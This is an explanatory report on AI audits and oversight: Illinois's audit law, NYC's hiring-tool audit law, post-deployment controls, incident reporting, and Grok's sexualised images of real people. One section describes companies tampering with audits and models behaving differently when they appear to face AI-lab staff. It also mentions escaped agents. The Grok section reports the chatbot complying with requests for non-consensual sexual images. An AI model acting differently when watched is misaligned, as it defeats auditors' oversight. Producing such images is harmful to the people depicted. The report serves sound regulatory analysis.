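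The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The text forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other and forbids any payment that depends on the result.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's trial | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
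| What may the fee depend on? | In practice, a favourable report | Accuracy, in the second year | Anything except the result |
| Who repeats the measurements? | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody is required to |

Illinois's system is closer to Gujarat's old one than to the one tested in the trial. A developer can't pay for a favorable report, but it can hire a different auditor next year. Publication and a named signatory do put some pressure on the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results. The state could cheaply improve the system by having a second auditor repeat a sample of the work.

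The audit's scope is also uncertain. The Illinois law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California's, so its frontier-model provisions may not apply to most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The law doesn't set an assurance level or expressly grant access to a model's internals, so an auditor who wants that access will have to argue that it is reasonably necessary.

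The White House Accord will bring in auditors sooner. The six companies that signed it are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a deadline the White House published four weeks in advance. Stan reports that each company also aims to convene an independent committee of its board by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The deadline only requires a company to hire an auditor, whether for a level 1 check of one chatbot or a level 2 examination of the whole company.

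### Will audits become box-ticking?

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace audits, because much of what matters is legitimately secret and most readers couldn't interpret it anyway. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for this work, but they are frank about how it could fail.

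If standards are detailed, companies may learn to satisfy a checklist instead of reducing risk. Standards that change every few years would also fall behind models that change every few months. Looser standards would let companies shop for an auditor who interprets them generously. Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation.

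Such a body could not fix the standards auditors have to apply. The earlier disputes over safety frameworks showed that it is hard to catch a company breaking its promises if it promises little. An auditor who checks a company against a vague framework can honestly report full compliance, and the public may take this to mean that the models are safe. A shallow audit could then be worse than none, particularly if a legislature rewarded the company with protection from lawsuits, which Brundage and colleagues warn against. Each report should at least state its assurance level and what the auditor did not examine.

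The shortage of auditors is the more immediate problem. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Chiodo believes that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues propose recruiting academics and letting large professional firms hire specialists as subcontractors. They think that with this help auditors could probably achieve broad coverage at the lower levels. This is a reason to start with modest audits of the few leading companies. The Illinois start date of 2028 leaves some time to train people.

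Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different arrangement in September 2026, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and a right to publish. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo agrees, saying that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Both also distrust Anthropic's plan to redact sensitive material, although Amodei promised not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

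Their objection is serious, but annual visitors would miss most of what embedded evaluators see. The July incidents, for example, unfolded over days. Regulators could rotate the evaluators, just as Gujarat limited how long an auditor could keep a client, and an outside body could decide disputes about redactions.

### Is the audited model the one people use?

A company can change a model after an auditor has examined it. Auditors could detect this by fingerprinting the model, which means recording the statistical pattern of its answers to fixed questions and later comparing that pattern with answers from the public service. A project called stampr-AI already looks for such changes. Brundage and colleagues report that the limits of these methods are poorly understood, and that little research has examined whether they can reveal a change to a filter or to the hidden instructions that accompany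 a model. Either change could make the product more dangerous without altering the model's parameters.

The sealed processors that could let outsiders study training data could also provide better proof of which model a company is running for its customers. Anthropic and AISI have tried evaluations inside such sealed environments, but so far only with small models that no customer uses. Cryptographic proofs could show that a company still runs the audited system without revealing how it works, but like those proposed for training data, they currently take too much computation for large models.

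An authentic record with a valid digital signature may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of 3,413 web addresses whose operator had to exclude 82 because its software might have captured only part of their content. They recommend that every important record state what it covers and what it leaves out.

### Companies and models that recognise the auditor

Cen and Alur trust query access partly because they think an AI system, unlike a hiring manager, will answer an auditor as it answers everyone else. That holds only if the company doesn't alter the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, reported by Reuters in 2025, in which Japanese regulators searched Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta monitored their search terms, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam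 ads that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

A company can cheat an audit by changing very few results. For example, a hiring tool might be allowed to favour one group by at most five percentage points but actually favour men by six. An auditor tests it on 200 men and 200 women. If the company changes two of the men from accepted to rejected, the men's acceptance rate falls by one point, the gap narrows to five, and the tool passes.

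The auditor can include some applicants for whom it already knows the tool's real answer, perhaps because it asked earlier through the public service. If 20 of the 400 are of this kind and the company can't tell which, the chance of catching two changed answers is

1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰ ≈ 10%.

If the company had to change 40 answers, the chance would be 88%. Godinot and colleagues therefore designed a protocol that makes small manipulations ineffective. The company must answer a much larger set of questions and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves only some of them, using a cryptographic method that hides from the company which ones were chosen. Because the company doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing. The method adds little computation and requires no change to the model. They worked it out for yes-or-no decisions, and it would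 be much harder to hide a test of an agent's work over several hours among decoy tests.

A model may also behave differently with an auditor. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported that frontier models responded differently to the same tasks when only the user's apparent identity changed. They tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised someone.

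Auditors could address several of these problems by also testing unannounced through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with those from the official audit. A difference could mean that the company had changed the model, altered its answers or given the auditor special treatment. Companies' terms of use can hinder this testing because they allow a company to suspend an account that probes for dangerous behaviour. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who probe in good faith. A law that requires audits could give auditors the same protection.

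## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software?

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Local Law 144 covers software that helps choose whom to hire or promote. It places duties on deployers (employers and employment agencies) but not on the companies that build the software. Published audits were meant to help job seekers avoid unfair tools and push employers toward fairer ones.

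### What employers have to do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that screening applicants counts as an employment decision but searching a résumé bank for people who haven't applied does not. Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day.

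The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can meet the "substantially" requirement: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

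Employers apply this test to themselves. Suppose one company gives a program's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. The law covers that use of the program. A second company that gives the same program's score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each owes its applicants no audit and no notice, even though it might reject exactly the same people.

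Wright and colleagues explain that the city regulates employers because it has no power over software companies based elsewhere. An employer therefore has to commission an audit of a program whose code and training data it usually can't see, and that the auditor often can't see either. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city doesn't approve auditors, and the employer or the software company chooses and pays them.

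### The impact ratio

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of one group and 45% of another, the first group's ratio is

0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67.

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and a court may find discrimination at a higher ratio or none at a lower one. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio.

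The ratio is easy to calculate, but it requires knowing each applicant's group, and many applicants don't say. Imagine that a tool selects 90 of 200 white applicants and 80 of 200 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.89. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all 100 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 80 out of 300 and the ratio would fall to 0.59. If it selected them all instead, Black applicants would have the higher rate. These extremes are unlikely, but the published figure of 0.89 would not show the range. The city also forbids auditors to infer missing data on race or sex.

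The city lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Suppose ten employers of equal size contribute data. Nine select half of the men and half of the women, while the tenth selects half of the men but only a quarter of the women. In the pooled data, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95, and the tenth employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.5.

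This happened with the vendor pymetrics, which scored job applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored for 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Among applicants who stated their race, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90 across all positions. But about 11% of positions, taken individually, showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 that chance would not easily explain. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

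Hiring software can also recommend against the same person repeatedly, which no group ratio reveals. Of the people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. An audit of one employer can't detect this, because it happens only when many employers use the same vendor.

For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group above the median score. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But an employer with many applicants may interview only those who score above 90. If 12% of men and 6% of women score that high, the ratio for interviews is 0.5. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi et al., 2023) found with real recruitment data that the median measure can miss bias this way.

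### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had recently hired the university's graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers verified the findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

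The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found 14 audits and 12 notices. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants, which the law allows. The low number of notices is therefore weaker evidence of non-compliance than the low number of audits.

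An employer may have no audit because it doesn't use a covered tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, which is a legal way to comply.

An outsider can't check this defence, because coverage depends on how much weight a company gives a score in its internal decisions. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The survey's 14 audits are consistent with a compliance rate of about 6%, if 90% of the 267 employers had used covered tools, or 100%, if only those 14 employers had.

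The defence probably doesn't explain all the missing audits. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid them to audit a covered tool and then declined to publish the result. Another employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but removed it before the students began searching. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, although auditors said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below it. The simplest explanation is that employers were more willing to publish good results, so the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

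### What 116 published audits contain

The largest study of the audits themselves is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Its six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city kept no public collection of them. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

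Just over half of the audits (53%) had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine in 386 found earlier because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. If each ratio had the same 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, an audit with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of including at least one low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

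Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if every applicant with missing data belonged to the group in question, as in the example above. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%. The second assumption is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

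Some audits provided little information about how the tools treated real applicants. The city permits invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated the scores with a random number function. With enough random scores, every group gets a ratio close to 1, however biased the tool is.

Other audits contained plain errors or unclear results. More than half included a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the legal definition because it compares every group with the most selected one. Several employers appeared to have published identical results from the same analysis without explaining why. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no tool that this auditor had failed.

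The annual requirement also seems to have had limited effect. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023, but only 13 had a follow-up from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. Others had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to follow a tool from year to year.

### The city finds one violation, the state finds seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review concluded that the system was "ineffective". Auditors posed as members of the public and called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software. Three quarters of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. One caller was told to send the complaint to the employer.

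The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations in the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

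The 17 are only potential violations, since nobody has fully investigated them. But the finding is more serious because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore covered only companies that had visibly tried to comply.

Complaints are unlikely to expose those companies either. The department asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, but an applicant who never received a notice may not know that the company used a tool.

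The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor the annual deadline and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to look for violations nobody had complained about, or to commit to investigating all 17 cases, so it has little way of knowing whether non-compliance is widespread.

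Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it.

### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. His first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's main concerns and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine has also said that the city's approach to AI will emphasise enforcing existing laws, according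 to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* in The Chief, a New York labour newspaper.

These changes make enforcement more likely, but as of early December 2026 there seems to be no public record of a fine or settlement under Local Law 144. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can win large penalties in other areas. It reports that this year it obtained an order for an employment agency to pay $2,266,500 for charging job seekers illegal fees. At $1,500 a day, a single violation of Local Law 144 would have to continue for more than four years to reach that amount.

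### Why hiding an audit can be the safer choice

An employer that gets a ratio of 0.7 has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing it gives evidence to rejected applicants and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. If the employer doesn't publish the audit, it risks a city fine. Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers advise clients to take that risk.

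The fine may be large enough. A single violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500, which is more than the $365,000 settlement in the EEOC's first case over a biased hiring algorithm, reached with the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2023. A large class action could cost far more. The bigger weakness is the low chance of being fined. If an employer puts that chance at 1% a year, even the maximum fine costs it only $5,475 a year on average. Raising the chance to 20% would deter the employer as much as making the fine 20 times larger.

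An employer can comply fully with the law without changing how it hires. According to the department's guide, the law requires no specific action after a bad audit result, and the department, which enforces the audit rule, can't order an employer to fix a biased tool. Other laws prohibit discrimination, but the agencies that enforce them don't routinely receive the audits. The city's Commission on Human Rights handles discrimination claims under city law, and the EEOC usually learns of a problem through a complaint.

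Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). This goes further than New York City's audit law, which requires measuring bias without prohibiting it, but someone still has to discover that the discrimination occurred.

Wright and colleagues suggest that a law could set a minimum impact ratio, but it would make more sense to fix the rules on coverage first. If employers could still decide for themselves whether they were covered, a minimum would give those with the worst tools another reason to say they were not. Wright and colleagues would cover any tool that reduces data about job seekers to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register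 an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. The city could also require employers that claim an exemption to file a short statement naming the tool and explaining why the law doesn't cover it. Inspectors could then check a random sample of these statements.

### Did hiring become fairer?

No published study appears to have measured whether Local Law 144 changed who gets hired. The studies so far count documents or examine their contents. The clearest sign of a change in practice is the employer that avoided automated tools for its New York City jobs, but the effect on applicants is unknown. People may be more or less biased than the software they replace, and the law doesn't require audits of their decisions.

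To measure the law's effect, researchers would need each applicant's demographic group, the tool's score and version, the cutoff, any human decision that followed, and the final hiring result. They would need these records from before and after July 2023, and for similar jobs that the law doesn't cover. Although the pymetrics data is unusually detailed, it ends before the law took effect and includes the tool's recommendations but not the employers' hiring decisions.

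An audit in Barcelona shows how much data can be missing even when an employment agency cooperates. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at a public agency that uses a commercial search platform. Men and women had nearly the same results overall, but women's impact ratio for reaching the shortlist was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries. The agency had no record of which candidates the platform had left out of its search results and did not systematically track what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer. Nobody over 55 appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. New York City's audits would not detect such an absence, because they don't have to consider age.

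The comparison with jobs the law doesn't cover matters because hiring can also change for reasons unrelated to the law. In Barcelona, for example, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. To learn whether Local Law 144 works, the city would also have to collect data on applicants who were not hired.

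## What can a regulator do once a system is in use?

New York's audits measure hiring tools that are already in use, but a bad result does not give the city the power to make an employer fix the tool. Other regulators have stronger options. The table lists the main ones in rough order of strength.

| Option | Who has to act | How fast it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Require monitoring | The company that runs the system | Seconds, if software checks each request |
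| Collect incident reports | The developer, then whoever reads the report | Days or weeks after discovery |
| Order a correction | The regulator, then the developer | Hours for a filter, months for retraining |
| Restrict access | The developer, or internet providers and app stores | Hours or days |
| Withdraw the system | The developer | Minutes on its own servers; impossible once it has published the parameters |
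| Fine the company | The regulator, often followed by a court | Months or years |
| Allow suits for damages | An injured person and a court | Usually years |

The first five can limit harm while it is still happening, but fines and damages usually come too late for that.

### Controls that companies already have

In September 2026, Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for governing a model while people use it. Six monitor use, for example by counting the tokens each customer consumes. Seven verify records, for example with a cryptographic signature on each action an agent takes. Seven control the model directly, through filters, usage limits, restrictions on an agent's tools, or an off switch.

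Ansari read the technical documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and some of Amazon's, and rated each mechanism on a four-point scale: technology in commercial use, two to three years away, five to ten years away, or purely speculative. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms were rated as technology in commercial use. Most of the other five would help outsiders check what a company tells them, for instance by proving mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer.

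The top rating means only that at least one large provider sells or uses the underlying technology. Companies already count tokens to bill their customers, but a regulator would still need some assurance that the counts were complete and had not been falsified. Ansari relied on documentation and did not test the mechanisms.

A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. Their ratings of the other two differed by one point, and the second rater was more cautious both times. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. Both disputed mechanisms are among the fifteen, so the total would be 13 under the second rater's ratings.

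Ansari also asked whom each mechanism could stop. Thirteen of the 20 were adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because such a state doesn't depend on any company's logs, filters or accounts. Three mechanisms still received a partial rating, including usage limits. That rating seems generous for usage limits, since a state with its own chips and copy of the model would never encounter them.

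These controls therefore suit a regulator trying to stop a cooperative company's customers from misusing its system. Such misuse accounts for a lot of everyday harm, but the controls are not suited to dealing with a hostile government.

### The privacy cost of watching users

Monitoring each request can reveal a user's illness, debts or plans to leave a spouse, whereas monitoring a training run reveals what a company's chips are doing. A company can count tokens or limit the number of requests without reading them. But to detect misuse, software usually has to examine the content, and somebody may have to read what it flags.

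Suppose people hold ten million conversations a day with a chatbot and 100 of them involve planning a serious crime. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,090 conversations a day, 90 of them correctly. If employees read them all, they will read about 10,000 innocent people's private conversations a day. A regulator can reduce that number by limiting monitoring to a few severe harms and requiring a second automatic check before a person reads anything.

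How long companies keep records matters too. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. Google keeps such logs for 90 days under its standard terms and 60 days for certain advanced models. Short periods protect users, but if a victim comes forward after four months, the evidence may be gone. Regulators can order a company to preserve records about a particular incident, which is less intrusive than making companies keep everyone's conversations for years.

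### Incident reports as a measurement

Incident reports can alert a regulator to a single event and show whether a kind of harm is becoming more common. The reporting deadline matters mostly for alerts. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

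The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice suggests limits for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. This is sensible because a regulator can do more about an attack on a power grid in the first two days than about most other incidents. But a deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident, as in the first days of the Hugging Face attack.

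A count of incident reports means little unless the regulator also knows how much each system is used. If one developer reports 40 incidents in ten billion tasks and another reports ten in 500 million, the first has four times as many reports, but its rate is four per billion tasks, compared with 20 for the second. A regulator who looked only at the number of reports would investigate the wrong company. The comparison also depends on what share of its incidents each company reports. If the first reports 80% and the second only 10%, the true rates are five and 200 per billion.

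Aviation and medicine have long experience of getting people to report problems. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which can't punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

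When people gain little from reporting problems, many problems go unreported, as in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. A later review, *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2009), found that health workers often thought only severe reactions needed a report, or feared looking foolish if they reported a mere suspicion.

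An AI reporting system could borrow several of these features: a short form, an explicit request for suspicions and near misses, and a recipient that doesn't impose penalties. California already sends reports to its Office of Emergency Services and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general, but a company's lawyers will still worry that the office may share a report with the attorney general. Protection should probably cover near misses but not actual harm, because otherwise a company could hurt people and escape the consequences by filing a form.

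### Grok's images before and after the restrictions

xAI's chatbot Grok offers an unusual chance to count harmful output before and after a company changed a live system. Grok has a public account on X, the social network under the same ownership. In December 2025 users began asking it in large numbers to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days. They estimated that at least 41% of those were sexualised images of women.

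The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a similar period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about three million in all. The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated a total of 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

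X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January (9 January in Europe). On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, provides the best comparison because it uses one definition throughout. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of its sample from the last week of December and in under 10% of images on 13 and 14 January. Conger and colleagues reported that the total number of images had also fallen, so the number of sexualised images on X must have fallen even more steeply than their share.

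The improvement was incomplete. After the new limits were introduced, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of people and told it that those people had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round, according to the security firm Malwarebytes. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled Grok's public conversations on X from 19 February to 27 March. Software screened 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, and a person checked the suspicious ones. In 1,526 of the 50,041, about 3%, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. These cases continued throughout the five weeks.

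| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| 29 December–8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images, including people in swimwear | 65% of images |
| 1–7 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal attire | Under 10% of images |
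| After the January limits | Reuters | Grok's responses to reporters' test prompts | 45 of 55, then 29 of 43 |
| 19 February–27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Requested sexualised images of real people | 3% of image conversations |

The table's first figure, 65%, and its last, 3%, measure different things, so they do not show a fall. The first includes anyone in swimwear, even an invented person, while the last includes only explicit requests about people who appeared to be real. Fortune (2026) reported another researcher's estimate of 85%, so changing the definition can double the share even within the same few weeks.

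The cause of the fall is also uncertain. AI Forensics recorded its low figure before or on the day that X announced the editing ban. The subscription rule may have driven away most of the people making these images, X may have added filters before announcing them, or the craze may have been fading. The number of requests that Grok refused would help distinguish these explanations, since a filter raises refusals while a fading craze lowers requests. The filters seem to have had at least some effect, since Conger and colleagues observed that after the ban Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

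Some of the activity may have moved to Grok's own website and app, which the restrictions didn't cover and where users could make far more explicit images in private. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok.com. Changing the software also doesn't remove images already posted. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported that 29 of the 101 images of children were still public on X on 15 January.

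Fontana and colleagues found that nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases in their sample, and 170 repeat requesters for more than half. X could also have suspended those accounts without changing the model, though some of the users would probably have opened new ones.

### Quick corrections and slow cases

Regulators responded quickly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and demanded an answer by 9 January. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its records about Grok until the end of the year. On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok and Ofcom opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January.

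X made its main changes under pressure from several governments, but apparently before any had issued a final order to correct the system. The law still seems to have influenced X, which said in a statement quoted by DW that it would block images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Speed mattered because Grok was posting about 490,000 images a day at its peak. At that rate, even a report filed at a 72-hour deadline would have arrived after almost 1.5 million images.

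The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. In October it narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content, and it has not announced a finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). During the investigation, Ofcom noticed that users could access some pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it.

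The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and it was still pending on 3 December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that X had filed three yearly risk reports under this law without assessing Grok in any of them. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. Enforcing existing rules would have helped on X, but AI Forensics notes that the Digital Services Act doesn't currently cover Grok's website and app. The AI Act's new ban on such systems, in force since 2 December, can fill that gap because it isn't limited to large platforms.

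The European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also fine the provider, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. As of early December, its known uses of these powers were requests for information, including those to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, and it had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall.

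If a regulator orders a correction that changes a model, the change can create new faults. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, explain that European guidelines judge a modification partly by whether it uses a third of the original training compute. Some editing techniques, however, substantially change a model's behaviour with almost no compute. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices get certain changes approved in advance. AI regulators could do the same for emergency corrections if the company names the tests it will repeat afterwards. Device makers' plans for such changes often omit technical details that an assessor would need, so a regulator should specify what a plan must contain.

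Legal costs may eventually influence companies more than any of these orders. When xAI's owner, SpaceX, prepared to sell shares to the public, it estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. But AI Forensics wrote in January that victims in the EU had no clear way to get a remedy, because the new product liability rules were untested.

### Models that nobody can recall

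X could change Grok in days because it ran on the company's servers. If xAI had published the parameters of the image model, people could have kept using the original on their own computers. A corrected version would have helped only if people installed it, and anyone who wanted the harmful images would have had no reason to.

Fine-tuning can remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, but Ansari points out that controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or the power to close an account, can stay in place as long as someone other than the user runs the service. A regulator can therefore still act against companies that offer open-weight models online. Ansari sees no shared means of monitoring copies on private computers and suggests controlling the hardware instead, but that is a poor solution when the model runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

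The remaining options involve the businesses around the model. In May 2025, *404 Media* reported that the model-sharing site Civitai had banned content depicting real people (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). The ban makes specialised versions of the model harder for a casual user to find, though it doesn't delete existing copies.

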